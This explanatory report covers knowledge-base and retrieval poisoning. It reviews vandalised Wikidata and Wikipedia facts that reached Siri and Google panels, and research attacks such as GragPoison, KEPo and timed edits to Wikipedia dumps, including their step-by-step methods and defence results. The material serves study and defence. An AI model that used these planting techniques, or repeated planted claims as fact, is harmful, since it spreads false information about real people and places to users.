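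According to Wikimedia's *RDF binding*, bulk downloads come in a full version and a truthy one. A developer who built a search index or training text from the truthy version would get the same employers that an ordinary query returns.

Software can also search in the other direction, for all Wikidata items with a certain value, such as everyone whose employer is Veldane, but these searches are less selective. In June 2026, Wikidata's developers discussed on Wikimedia Phabricator whether to let users limit them to best-ranked statements, but the proposal stalled while they decided how to do it. Until they add that limit, Whitmoor could appear in a list of Veldane's employees even if the statement that she works for Harrow Bay is ranked "preferred".

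Editors also use ranks to correct errors. They can leave a wrong value on the item and mark it as deprecated, partly so that nobody adds it again in good faith. But according to the help page, even a deprecated statement must have a source that makes the claim. If an attacker invented Whitmoor's job at Veldane, editors should delete the statement, which leaves no warning on the item for the next editor.

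### Two edits on Wikidata and two on Wikipedia

In four well-documented incidents, a product from Apple or Google repeated a false value that somebody had put in a public source.

| When it appeared | Entity and field | False value | Site edited | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Bulgaria, national anthem | "Despacito" | Wikidata | Siri |
| May 2018 | California Republican Party, ideology | Nazism | Wikipedia | Google's knowledge panel |
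| July 2018 | Stan Lee, date of death | 2 July 2018 | Wikidata | Siri |
| August 2026 | Sam Altman, date of death | 12 August 2026 | Wikipedia | Google's knowledge panel |

The Wikipedia equivalent of a Wikidata statement is usually a line in the infobox, the summary table at the top of an article. An accurate Wikidata item doesn't protect a product that takes the fact from the article.

Segarra (2017) reported the first incident on 5 October in *Siri Thought ‘Despacito’ Was the National Anthem of Bulgaria*. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was naming "Despacito", one of that year's biggest pop hits, as Bulgaria's anthem. According to iDrop News' *Siri Believed Smash-Hit ‘Despacito’ Was Bulgaria’s National Anthem*, Apple fixed the answer within about a day, and Google Assistant reportedly didn't have the problem. Journalists didn't know the cause at the time. Some blamed Microsoft's Bing, which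 Apple had just replaced with Google as the source of Siri's web results.

Trokhymovych and colleagues trace Siri's answer that Bulgaria's anthem was "Despacito" to vandalism of the country's Wikidata item, and their paper reproduces an edit to the item as an example. The edit and Siri's answer are very unlikely to have matched by chance, because "Despacito" is such an odd choice of anthem. The song has its own Wikidata item, so the edit also falsely linked two real entities.

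In the second Siri case, a journalist's son asked how old the comic-book writer Stan Lee was, and Siri answered that Lee had died on 2 July 2018. Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018) traces the error to a Wikidata user who added a date of death to Lee's item. Gizmodo estimated that the error lasted less than a day, and Apple declined to comment. The false date was plausible because Lee was 95, and he died that November.

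Siri also took material from Wikipedia. iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia* describes a dispute of about two hours in which three accounts kept adding an obscene picture to Donald Trump's page and other editors kept removing it. The picture Siri showed for Trump changed back and forth with the page. Siri therefore seems to have been retrieving content from Wikipedia almost live, in which case even an edit that lasted a few minutes could reach users.

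Someone without a registered account added "Nazism" to the California Republican Party's list of ideologies, which included conservatism and market liberalism, and Google's panel then showed it with the others. Reports disagree about the timing. The journalism institute Poynter (2018) used the page's edit log to date the change to about 07:40 UTC on 31 May, and found that an editor removed it within a minute. It concluded that Google had copied the page before the removal.

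Search Engine Land's *Google's reliance on Wikipedia makes it vulnerable to search pranks* (2018), citing the Associated Press, reports that somebody added the word on 24 May, that it stayed for a week, and that editors caught a second attempt immediately. Both reports can be right if Poynter described only the second attempt. Google would then have had a week to copy the false value, and is much more likely to have copied it in that time than in a single minute.

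Google told Poynter that it has systems to catch vandalism before it reaches search results, but that "occasionally errors get through". It also said that over 99.9% of the Wikipedia edits that appear in panels aren't vandalism. False facts could still appear regularly, because Wikipedia was receiving about ten edits a second, or 864,000 a day. If we assume, for illustration, that one edit in a hundred reached a panel, a failure rate of 0.1% would let through eight or nine vandalised edits a day.

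### Sam Altman's false death

The most recent incident has the most precise timeline. The technology site tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* reconstructs it from Wikipedia's edit history and posts by users. All times are in UTC on 12 August 2026:

- **09:47:** An editor rewrites the opening of the Wikipedia biography of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to claim that he was assassinated in Seattle that day.
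- **10:29:** A volunteer reverses the edit, 42 minutes later.
- **12:36:** A user posts a screenshot of Google's knowledge panel with the false date of death.
- **12:39:** A second account puts the date back into the article, and editors remove it within minutes.

Kolbe, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life*, add that several temporary accounts, which Wikipedia assigns to people who edit without registering, briefly restored the claim. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman 'Declared Dead' for 43 Minutes* (2026) counts 22 edits to the Wikipedia article that day, compared with five earlier in the month. The 43 minutes in its headline is roughly how long the first false edit stayed up. Google's panel took longer to correct, though no public record shows how much longer.

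The panel gave a date of death but still described Altman as "CEO of OpenAI" and "an American entrepreneur". The vandal had changed the whole biography to the past tense, so the panel can't have been a straight copy of the vandalised page. Google may update the date and the description separately, or the description may already have been restored when the user took the screenshot. In either case, a simple check for contradictions could have caught the error.

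McNeal (2026), in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*, quotes Google's public reply that the date "was not a manual change by Google" and reports its statement that vandalism of public sources can affect what Search displays. Google had given Poynter nearly the same explanation eight years earlier. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that volunteers had reversed the false edits within one to 43 minutes and deal with most vandalism within ten minutes. Wikipedia then limited editing of the page to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits.

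tbreak, citing a reconstruction by Search Engine Watch, attributes the false death date to the Knowledge Graph and rules out Google's generated summaries. Some other coverage blames generative AI. OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO*, a machine-written entry in the organisation's list of AI incidents, attributes the error to Google's "AI-powered search".

So none of the four incidents shows a modern language model repeating a false field. The blog post *The correction runs on a different clock* by onyxdigital (2026) also reports no evidence that one repeated the false claim of Altman's death after editors had removed it. The risk to chatbots is an inference, but a reasonable one, because Google's AI Mode takes facts from the Knowledge Graph. Someone who asked AI Mode about Altman that morning could have received the same false date.

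### The second executive

Reports soon claimed that vandals had edited another AI executive's Wikipedia biography on 13 August, and that Google's panel had again shown a date of death. The blogger behind onyxdigital had planned to use the case, but read six months of edits to the biography and found none that said the executive had died. The story seems to have come only from the Indian edition of Business Insider, whose headline grouped the two executives together.

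Only one person made this check, but it is specific, and anyone can repeat it because Wikipedia's edit histories are public. The panel may still have been wrong, since the blogger had seen screenshots of it. The error could have come from a change to the executive's Wikidata item or another source, or from Google itself. Until somebody identifies an edit, the case shouldn't count as an example of spoofing.

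### Is anyone doing this in an organised way?

The four incidents are strong evidence that one person can change what a major product displays, but weak evidence of organised spoofing, because they all look like pranks. A prank works only if people notice it, so the false value has to be absurd or shocking. Someone who wanted a false binding to last would pick a believable value, as the attacker does when giving Whitmoor a job at Veldane.

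PhoneArena's *Last weekend Google spread the date that Eminem died* describes how Google's panel for the rapper gave 10 December as his date of death. Newsweek reported that the same false date appeared for another rapper, Bia, after someone edited her Wikipedia page. The matching dates hint at a pattern, since one person may have chosen both targets or a second person may have copied the first. Even if one person did both, it would still look like a prank.

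Companies have deliberately edited Wikipedia to influence Google. In 2019, an advertising agency working for the clothing brand The North Face replaced photographs in Wikipedia articles about outdoor destinations with pictures that included the brand's products, to get them to the top of Google's image results. This was paid editing meant to influence another company's search results, so it is closer to organised spoofing than the death hoaxes are. However, it advertised a brand and didn't attach a name to the wrong entity.

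There is also evidence of political campaigns on Wikipedia. *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019) cites reports by Wikipedia's own community of possible attacks, and press reports of attacks that foreign governments presumably organised or supported. It notes that the press had not documented similar campaigns by Western governments, so the published cases may give a one-sided picture. Propaganda of this kind can work just by persuading an article's readers, so it provides little evidence that anyone changes affiliation fields to mislead software.

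People do organise to mislead AI systems by means other than knowledge bases. In June 2026, Search Assist, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI answer feature, falsely stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. AI Incident Database's *Search engines* links the answer to web content associated with r/poisonai, a Reddit forum. One of the pages that Search Assist cited was a fabricated news article. DuckDuckGo said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" the feature. Web pages may be easier for attackers to use, since they can publish a page without permission and no volunteer editor can reverse it.

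A criminal would gain more from replacing the link to an official website than from any of these pranks. In June 2025, Search Engine Roundtable reported that buttons in some of Google's knowledge panels led to the wrong sites. An attacker could cause that by changing a website field, but a matching error inside Google would look the same to users. Researchers could look for such attacks more directly by searching Wikidata's edit history for official websites changed to newly registered domains, then checking whether any product had repeated the new address.

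That kind of search is needed because known incidents are a poor guide to how often people make quieter edits. Thousands of people look up Altman, and they noticed the false report of his death within hours. Less famous people have fewer readers to catch such errors. onyxdigital recounts that a false Wikipedia biography linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations. That claim was far more shocking than a wrong employer, yet it stayed up from May to September 2005.

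Nathan Matias, then a researcher at Princeton, expected the same weakness when Poynter asked in 2018 about misinformation spreading from Wikipedia to other platforms. He thought Wikipedia would cope well with breaking news and that the greater risk lay "on the fringes of knowledge and attention". The Wikimedia Foundation told Poynter it had seen no rise in vandalism as more companies began to use Wikipedia. But it said it had no data on vandalism meant to manipulate other platforms, so it could have missed an increase in such edits.

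## How far can a few planted facts change a model's answers?

The incidents on live services show that a false field can reach the public, but they show little about how often a planted fact would change an answer. Researchers measure this by copying a knowledge base, adding false triples to the copy, and comparing a system's answers to the same questions before and after.

The first experiments of this kind targeted knowledge graph embeddings rather than chatbots. These embeddings represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers so that software can predict missing links. As Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *GraphRAG under Fire*, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2019 that changing a small number of triples could significantly alter these predictions. In 2021, Bhardwaj and colleagues used patterns the software had learned, such as relations that hold in both directions, to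 choose their false triples. In 2023, Xi and colleagues attacked query answering instead of link prediction, and corrupted the answers to chosen queries without affecting the rest.

### A believable path to a wrong answer

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, brought this kind of attack to KG-RAG, which retrieves triples from an existing graph. (They are a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who tested agents with two matching records.)

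Their attacker can add triples but can't change or delete any, and each new triple has to use entities and relations already in the graph. The attacker can read the graph and knows which question to corrupt, but doesn't know the correct answer and can't see the system's search method, model or prompts. In terms of the Whitmoor example, this attack adds false links between real entities.

The paper illustrates the idea with a question about which country *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed in. It was filmed in Massachusetts, so the right answer is the United States. The attacker adds a single link between Manchester and England. A system can then follow links from the film to Manchester, then to England, and then to the United Kingdom, which it gives as the answer. Every place on the path is real, and England does have a city called Manchester, so the false path looks reasonable. The paper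 doesn't report this example as a test result.

In the experiment itself, the attack on each question had three steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote five wrong but plausible answers, and software matched them to entities in the graph.
2. A language model trained on the graph suggested relation paths, which are sequences of relations (r₁, r₂, …, rₗ) that might lead from the entity in the question to an answer.
3. Software followed each path through real triples up to the last relation, reaching some entity e. It then added the triple (e, rₗ, wrong answer).

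The false parent organisation in the Whitmoor example fits this pattern. The relation path is (employer, parent organisation), and the attacker only has to plant the second link. If the graph contains no usable first link, the attacker plants both, using a random entity as the bridge.

The researchers allowed four planted triples for each wrong answer, or 20 per question. They added these to an extract of the graph that held about 4,200 triples on average, so the planted ones made up less than half a percent.

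### What twenty triples did

Zhao and colleagues tested four KG-RAG systems on two standard question sets, WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions. About two-thirds of the 1,628 questions in WebQSP need only one link to answer, while most of the 3,531 in ComplexWebQuestions need at least two. Both sets rely on Freebase, a public knowledge base that Google has since closed.

Many of the questions have several right answers, so the researchers scored lists. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the system gave. The F1 score combines them:

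F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Exact match is stricter, and counts a question only if the system's list contains all the right answers and nothing else. These are the results on WebQSP, as percentages:

| System | F1 before | F1 after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.34 | 38.06 | 45.76 | 8.85 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.94 | 50.22 | 51.29 | 27.52 |
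| GCR | 71.07 | 63.94 | 44.29 | 34.52 |
| G-retriever | 52.39 | 46.31 | 31.88 | 25.86 |

The figures here come from the paper's results table and work out to a 46% fall in SubgraphRAG's exact match, though the paper's text gives 65% at one point.

The position of the planted triples mattered far more than their number. When the researchers instead added 20 triples that linked the question's entity to random entities, RoG's F1 fell only to 67.38, and the other systems each lost less than one point.

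Although RoG lost four-fifths of its exact matches, it still gave at least one right answer to 75.6% of the questions, down from 85.9%. Recall fell from 76.1% to 63.9%, while precision fell from 74.0% to 34.2%. So the attack mostly added wrong answers to RoG's lists, and removed right ones less often. That makes sense when the attacker can't delete anything, because the system can still retrieve the true triples. For Whitmoor, the most likely result would be an answer that names both Harrow Bay and Veldane.

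In one of the paper's tests, RoG was asked what language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, to a government position. Before the attack, RoG followed a path from Bachelet to Chile and answered Spanish. Afterwards it also retrieved a path that gave her German nationality, and others that listed Italian, Portuguese, French, German and Dutch as languages of Chile. Its new answer was Italian, German, French and Spanish, in that order.

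The answer key for this question lists five languages, including Spanish and Mapudungun. RoG's first answer therefore had perfect precision but a recall of one in five, for an F1 of 0.33. Its second had a precision of one in four and the same recall, for an F1 of 0.22. RoG left out the planted Portuguese and Dutch, although it had retrieved both, and the researchers don't know why.

The order of the answers matters too, since many people will read only the first one. RoG put a planted answer first for 43% of WebQSP questions, and the other three systems did so for 14% to 19%.

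The drops in F1 were smaller on ComplexWebQuestions. RoG fell from 54.86 to 36.45, SubgraphRAG from 49.74 to 41.82 and GCR from 52.31 to 46.93. The researchers attribute the smaller drops partly to the difficulty of the questions, since the systems had fewer correct answers to lose. They left out G-retriever because it would have needed over 100 hours to process the data.

### Why did GCR hold up better than RoG?

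RoG and GCR both retrieve paths through the graph. RoG uses one graph-trained model to select which relations to follow and to write the answer. GCR uses a graph-trained model only to propose several paths, each with a candidate answer. A general-purpose model, GPT-3.5-turbo in these tests, then produces the final answer. Zhao and colleagues think using two models in this way probably protects GCR, presumably because the second model can reject a candidate that conflicts with what it learned in training.

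The model that writes the final answer can't fully explain GCR's advantage over RoG. In another test, the researchers kept RoG's retrieved paths the same and changed only that model. With GPT-3.5-turbo writing the answers, RoG still lost 36% of its F1, while GCR lost 10% with the same model. Most of GCR's advantage therefore probably comes from the paths and candidates that reach the final model.

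The attack also suited RoG unusually well. The relation paths in the attack's second step came from the public model that RoG uses to plan its searches, so the planted triples were likely to turn up in those searches. Zhao and colleagues argue that the attack still counts as blind, since the attacker never observes the deployed system. That's fair, but a real attacker may not know which planning model a system uses. The results for GCR and SubgraphRAG are probably a better guide to what such an attacker could do.

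The test with different answer models also led Zhao and colleagues to conclude that models with stronger graph reasoning are easier to mislead. The table shows RoG's F1 with each model:

| Model that wrote the answer | Before | After | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG's graph-trained model | 70.34 | 38.06 | 32.3 | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 61.33 | 37.31 | 24.0 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.69 | 33.00 | 24.7 | 43% |
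| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.51 | 36.19 | 20.3 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.20 | 32.02 | 22.2 | 41% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.00 | 22.78 | 18.2 | 44% |

The conclusion roughly holds when losses are measured in points, though much of the pattern arises because better models have more points to lose. It mostly disappears when losses are measured as a share of each model's original score. Llama 2, the weakest model, lost nearly as large a share as the graph-trained one, and its exact match score fell proportionally more than any other model's, from 7.49 to 0.25.

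There is still a plausible reason to expect the effect. Training on a graph teaches a model to answer by following the graph's paths, and a planted path has the same form as a true one. A general-purpose model, by contrast, relies more on other knowledge. The graph-trained model led GPT-4 by nine points before the attack and by less than one point afterwards.

### Most planted triples get through retrieval

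RoG and SubgraphRAG retrieved at least one planted triple for over 90% of the attacked questions, but the models that wrote the answers filtered out some of these triples. On ComplexWebQuestions, when SubgraphRAG had retrieved a planted answer, its response included one only about half the time. When a response did include planted answers, they tended to make up a large part of it. Planting more than four triples per wrong answer made little further difference.

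Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, also locate the main weakness in retrieval, although they reworded the questions instead of changing the graph. They studied GNN-RAG, a system that links the names in a question to entities, extracts the part of the graph around them, uses a neural network to find likely answers in that extract, and then has a language model write the reply.

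In one experiment, researchers reworded questions without changing the entities or the correct answer, for instance by asking about an intermediate entity first. On ComplexWebQuestions, exact match fell from 52.9% to 0.68%. To find out which stage had failed, they gave the system the reworded questions with the extracts chosen for the original questions, and exact match returned to 52.76%. They attributed 52.08 of the 52.22 points lost to the choice of extract. The right answer appeared in 74% of the new extracts, but usually without a path the system could follow to it.

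Entity linking may still account for part of the 52-point loss. In a milder test, Kumar and Mishra replaced only the words for a relation with a synonym, and exact match still fell to 20.3%. They attribute most of that drop to the fact that the original extracts started from entities known to be correct, while the new ones started from entities that the automatic linker chose.

How far performance falls also depends on how the system retrieves facts. EPR-KGQA, which searches for whole patterns of connected relations at once, still ranked a right answer first for 59.2% of the rearranged questions. Retrieval failures matter for poisoning because a planted path has less competition when the true one is missing from the results.

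In a diagnostic test, Kumar and Mishra also swapped the entity in each question for another of the same kind. The linker then found a correct entity in 23.1% of ComplexWebQuestions questions, down from 57.4%, and in 14.1% of WebQSP questions, down from 68.3%. Correct answers fell almost to zero on both. The graph contained no answer for 45.6% of the swapped ComplexWebQuestions questions, so those failures are weak evidence about linking. On WebQSP, however, giving the system the right entity raised exact match from 0.06% to 44.6%. The swapped entities weren't namesakes, but the result suggests that a system that starts from the wrong Clara Whitmoor will seldom find the right one.

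### When a model builds the graph itself

On Wikidata, people decide whether two women called Clara Whitmoor need separate items. A GraphRAG system builds its graph from documents, usually without anyone making that decision. Software splits the text into chunks, and a language model lists the entities and relations it finds in each one. The software then merges the lists, normally combining mentions with the same name into one node (a point in the graph). If a company loads a Harrow Bay newsletter and a Veldane staff list, the graph may end up with one Clara Whitmoor who has two employers, even though both documents are accurate.

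The same merging helps an attacker. Poisoning Wikidata means editing a public record that other people can inspect and correct. To poison a self-built graph, the attacker only has to get a document into the collection, perhaps by publishing a web page that the operator's software copies. The model then extracts the false claim as a relation, and the software attaches it to the real entity's node because the names match. But the attacker has less control over the result, because they usually can't see the graph and the model may leave out or reword the claim.

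Liang and colleagues found that this indirectness gives some protection. They first tested PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on ordinary retrieval-augmented generation that plants short passages repeating the question and stating a wrong answer. Across four sets of questions, the attack succeeded 69.5% to 97.4% of the time against a system that retrieved plain text. It succeeded 57.6% to 68.4% of the time against GraphRAG, Microsoft's original graph-based system, and 56.8% to 63.2% against LightRAG, a simpler alternative. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini.

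The paper gives two reasons. When a chunk contains both the true and the false claim, the model that builds the graph tends to write the accurate description. GraphRAG also prioritises relations between well-connected entities, and an entity that appears only in a planted passage has few connections.

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack for these systems, called GragPoison. In their running example, one person asks how to mitigate the Stuxnet malware and another asks how to detect it. Both answers depend on the technique that Stuxnet uses, which the graph records as "DLL injection". GragPoison plants text that names another real technique, "process hollowing", and this one false fact changes both answers. Further text links the false technique to supporting entities, which gives it the connections that PoisonedRAG's claims lacked.

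The planted text also presents the true fact as out of date, with a recent date and a reason for the change, to keep the model from detecting a contradiction. The date mattered most. Removing it lowered the success rate by 18.3 points on average, compared with 11.6 points for removing the reason.

GragPoison succeeded on 75.8% to 96.4% of questions with GraphRAG, and each false relation affected between two and four questions on average. The success rates count any wrong answer, so they include mistakes that GraphRAG would have made anyway. But the rates were almost as high, at 73.8% to 95.0%, in a second test that counted only wrong answers chosen in advance.

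*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of an outdated fact further. The attacker asks the target system the question, then has a language model write a dated history that leads from the system's true answer to the false one. A KEPo document about Whitmoor might begin with her real job at Harrow Bay, describe a takeover, and finish with her working for Veldane today. Because most of the story concerns real entities, the false claim joins a well-connected part of the graph.

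Chen and colleagues compared several attacks on the same questions. The table gives the share of answers that supported the attacker's claim, averaged over three sets of questions. Local search starts from entities that resemble the question, and global search starts from summaries of large clusters of entities.

| System | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text retrieval | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
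| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

Every attack in these tests was less effective against a graph than against plain text, though for KEPo the difference was sometimes small. Global search was the hardest to corrupt, because a few planted documents barely change the summary of a large cluster.

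GragPoison did worse in Chen and colleagues' tests than in its designers' own. With GraphRAG's local search, it reached 80.2% on MuSiQue, a question set both teams used, compared with 89.2% in the original paper. On a newer set of medical questions, it reached only 28.7%. Chen and colleagues also report a stricter figure for KEPo, counting only questions that GraphRAG had answered correctly before the attack. By that measure, KEPo's average with local search was 63.1% instead of 72.2%.

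Changing the model that wrote the answers made little difference. Chen and colleagues tried models from the Gemini, Claude 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families with LightRAG. On one set of questions about stories, KEPo's success rate with local search stayed between 62.9% and 64.0%.

An attacker who can alter existing documents may need even less text. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes one attack that changed the answers it targeted more than 93% of the time. Another broke up the whole graph and cut accuracy from 95% to 50% by modifying less than 0.05% of the text. Chen and colleagues left these attacks out of their comparison because the attacker has to see the system's documents. This requirement rules out most outsiders, but perhaps not an employee or a contributor to a shared collection.

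### The defences in these papers

Zhao and colleagues didn't test any defences. Liang and colleagues tried five against GragPoison:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewording the user's question | Success fell by at most 2.9 points |
| Letting the model use its own knowledge as well | Success fell by at most 5.8 points |
| Answering three times and comparing the reasoning | Stopped about 10% of attacks on two sets of questions, but had no effect on cybersecurity |
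| Flagging text that looks machine-written | Little better than chance on text by GPT-4o |
| Labelling each passage with a trust score | Success fell from 89.2% to 45.7% on MuSiQue |

Rewording the question fails because the new version still leads to the same entities. The detector for machine-written text did slightly better on passages written by Llama 3.1, but catching 80% of them meant also flagging 60% of the clean text.

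The trust scores helped most, but the researchers knew which passages they had planted. They gave the planted passages three out of five and the clean ones five. A real operator would have to work out which sources deserve the lower score. Even with perfect labels, nearly half of the attacks succeeded.

Chen and colleagues tested three defences against KEPo, and none lowered its success rate by even one point. One reworded the question, and the other two guarded against hidden commands, either by telling the model to ignore them or by scanning the retrieved text for them. KEPo's documents contain false history but no commands, so those two defences had nothing to block.

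### A stricter test with a current model

The newest of these experiments produced much lower success rates. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a LightRAG system built from official guidance on UK building regulations, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash writing the answers. The 150 questions covered requirements such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The thesis's hypotheses were registered before the first attack, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

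A PoisonedRAG-style attack with five planted passages per question succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%). A version of GragPoison aimed at the graph succeeded on 22 questions (about 15%). Liang and colleagues found the graph attack more effective, and the thesis had predicted the same, but the difference here could be due to chance.

The thesis defined success more narrowly, requiring the answer to contain the attacker's value and none of the correct ones. The attacks worked on about 60% and 50% of the poisoned answers under a looser test, which only required the correct value to disappear. The adapted GragPoison also left out the claim that the true fact was out of date, which had been the most effective part of the original.

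A small additional test suggests how much that omission mattered. The thesis planted fake notices of a 2026 amendment for three rules and asked about each rule repeatedly. All 18 answers gave the false value and said the amendment had replaced the old rule. The scoring still marked many of them correct because they also mentioned the old value. A builder who followed those answers would have used the wrong measurement, though three rules are too few to estimate a reliable rate.

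Poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 points, but the share of answers with firm words such as "must" fell by only 4.3 points, so the wording gave readers little warning of the errors.

The thesis then tested three defences against its graph attack, separately and together:

- **Source filter:** This moved passages from documents outside an approved list so far down the ranking that the model never received them. Accuracy on poisoned questions rose from 42% to 86%, with no measurable loss on clean ones. With a different search setting, however, the filter cost 32 points of accuracy on clean questions.
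- **Graph check:** This compared numbers in the graph with a table of official values. It had no measurable effect, partly because the planted claims concerned where a rule applied and didn't state a number.
- **Citation check:** This withheld any answer that a second model couldn't confirm from the cited text. It refused 72% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean ones fell from 90% to 15%.

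The citation check looks effective if judged only by the attack success rate, because a refusal counts as a failed attack. He therefore argues that researchers should always report refusals next to success rates.

The source filter was also incomplete because it removed only passages. LightRAG gives the model descriptions of entities and relations too, and these don't record which documents they came from. In two cases examined closely in the thesis, the planted claim still reached the model through these descriptions, as did a genuine amendment that was missing from the approved list. So once a false claim about Whitmoor enters her description in a self-built graph, blocking the page it came from may not be enough, and the operator might have to rebuild her record from the remaining documents.

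### What carries over to live services

The success rates in these studies don't measure how often the attacks would work on a public chatbot. Zhao and colleagues planted their triples directly in extracts of Freebase prepared separately for each question. Nobody was looking for false edits, and the system read each extract as soon as it was ready. On Wikidata, a false link has to last until some system reads or copies it, and 20 unusual additions around one person could attract attention.

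The experiment was too easy on the systems in other ways. Zhao and colleagues allowed the attacker only to add facts, on the grounds that knowledge bases such as Wikidata require extra permissions to edit or delete them, but most Wikidata items require no such permissions. An attacker who replaced the true value would probably do more harm, because RoG's results suggest that the surviving true triples kept many right answers in its lists. The planted triples also had no ranks, which on Wikidata could favour either the false statement or the true one.

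Another limitation is that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are long out of date. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, with facts from Wikidata. Each of the 125 questions came with 50 triples, some of which formed the path to the answer. Replacing all the other triples with facts about unrelated entities made no measurable difference to F1 (0.579 before, 0.583 after). This fits the weak effect of random triples in the 2025 study. A false fact seems to do little harm unless it lies on a path that could answer the question.

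Canedo also replaced all 50 triples, including those on the path. When the instructions allowed only the supplied facts, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005, mainly because the models declined to answer. When the models could also use what they had learned in training, it fell from 0.627 to 0.231. Canedo points out that this wasn't a poisoning attack, because nobody had chosen the new facts to mislead and the true ones were missing. A real attacker would supply a believable answer, which would make a model less likely to decline.

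The remaining 0.231 came almost entirely from questions that the models could already answer from memory, without the graph. Given the wrong facts, they scored 0.551 on those questions and 0.006 on the others. Li and Shi's results suggest that models would often be unable to answer questions about somebody like Whitmoor from memory, so experiments on better-known people and places may underestimate the risk to her.

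## Why does a wrong identification outlast its correction?

When an editor removes a false employer, Veldane Chemicals, from the toxicologist Clara Whitmoor's Wikidata item, the edit corrects only one database. By then, the error may have affected the answers to many different questions, and other databases may have copied it. Systems that read the live item will answer all those questions correctly again, but the copies stay wrong until somebody replaces them.

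### One false statement, many wrong answers

Suppose Veldane has replaced Harrow Bay as the employer on Whitmoor's item. The error affects any question whose answer depends on where she works:

| Question | Effect of the false employer |
|---|---|
| Where does the toxicologist Clara Whitmoor work? | The answer is Veldane |
| Which toxicologists work at Harrow Bay? | The list leaves her out |
| Which scientists does Veldane employ? | The list includes her |
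| Who owns the organisation she works for? | The answer is Veldane's owner |
| Was her study of a Veldane solvent independent? | The answer suggests it wasn't |
| Which Clara Whitmoor works for Veldane? | Both women match |

If a chatbot's operator blocks only the answer that somebody complained about, the other five stay wrong.

A single web page can have a similarly wide effect. Indicator describes a draft paper by Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov on research agents, models that search the web at length before they write a report. The agents often relied on the same few Reddit and Wikipedia pages for a whole topic, no matter how the user phrased the question. Adding as few as 13 words to one of those pages led the agents to recommend products that don't exist.

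False facts that a model learned in training have a less uniform effect. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight open models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then used each model in a guessing game. A simple program picked a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions about groups of four. In direct tests, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time, but in the game, the program picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

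Overall accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, so some of the damage was other wrong picks. A model that had memorised the wrong employer for Whitmoor would probably name Veldane when asked directly, but its answers to the other questions in the table would be harder to predict.

### How likely is a copy to include an error?

According to tbreak, the first false report of Sam Altman's death stayed on Wikipedia for 41 minutes. If software copies a knowledge base at one random moment each week, an error that lasts 41 of the week's 10,080 minutes has about a 0.4% chance of being in the copy. An error that lasts a month gets into every weekly copy made during that month.

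| How long the error lasts | Chance of reaching at least one weekly copy | Average number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 41 minutes | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| 1 day | 14% | 0.14 |
| 3 days | 43% | 0.43 |
| 1 week | 100% | 1 |
| 30 days | 100% | 4.3 |

One error that lasts a month therefore produces as many false copies as about a thousand errors that last 41 minutes each. A wrong employer for a little-known toxicologist could easily go uncorrected for a month, so errors that few people notice matter more than conspicuous ones.

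Copying less often doesn't reduce the average time a copy contains the error. With weekly copies, the 41-minute error has a 0.4% chance of staying in the copy for a week. With hourly copies, it has a 68% chance of staying for an hour. The average is 41 minutes either way, but weekly copying produces a few long errors instead of many short ones. The average rises only when somebody makes one copy and keeps using it for years.

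The calculation also assumes that the error's timing is random, but an attacker can choose when to edit. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how Wikipedia made its dumps, the bulk copies it publishes for reuse. In 2022, the software copied the English Wikipedia twice a month, working through the articles in a fixed order. The researchers could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour, so many false edits timed this way would have lasted long enough to be copied.

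The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have reached the dump for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and they didn't account for the blocks and rate limits that would stop many attempts. They told Wikimedia about the weakness before they published.

As one defence, they proposed holding each dump for a day and applying any reversals that trusted editors made in the meantime. They estimated that a one-day wait would catch 90% of the edits that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. The delay would do little about an error that nobody notices for a month.

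### Panels, mirrors and old dumps

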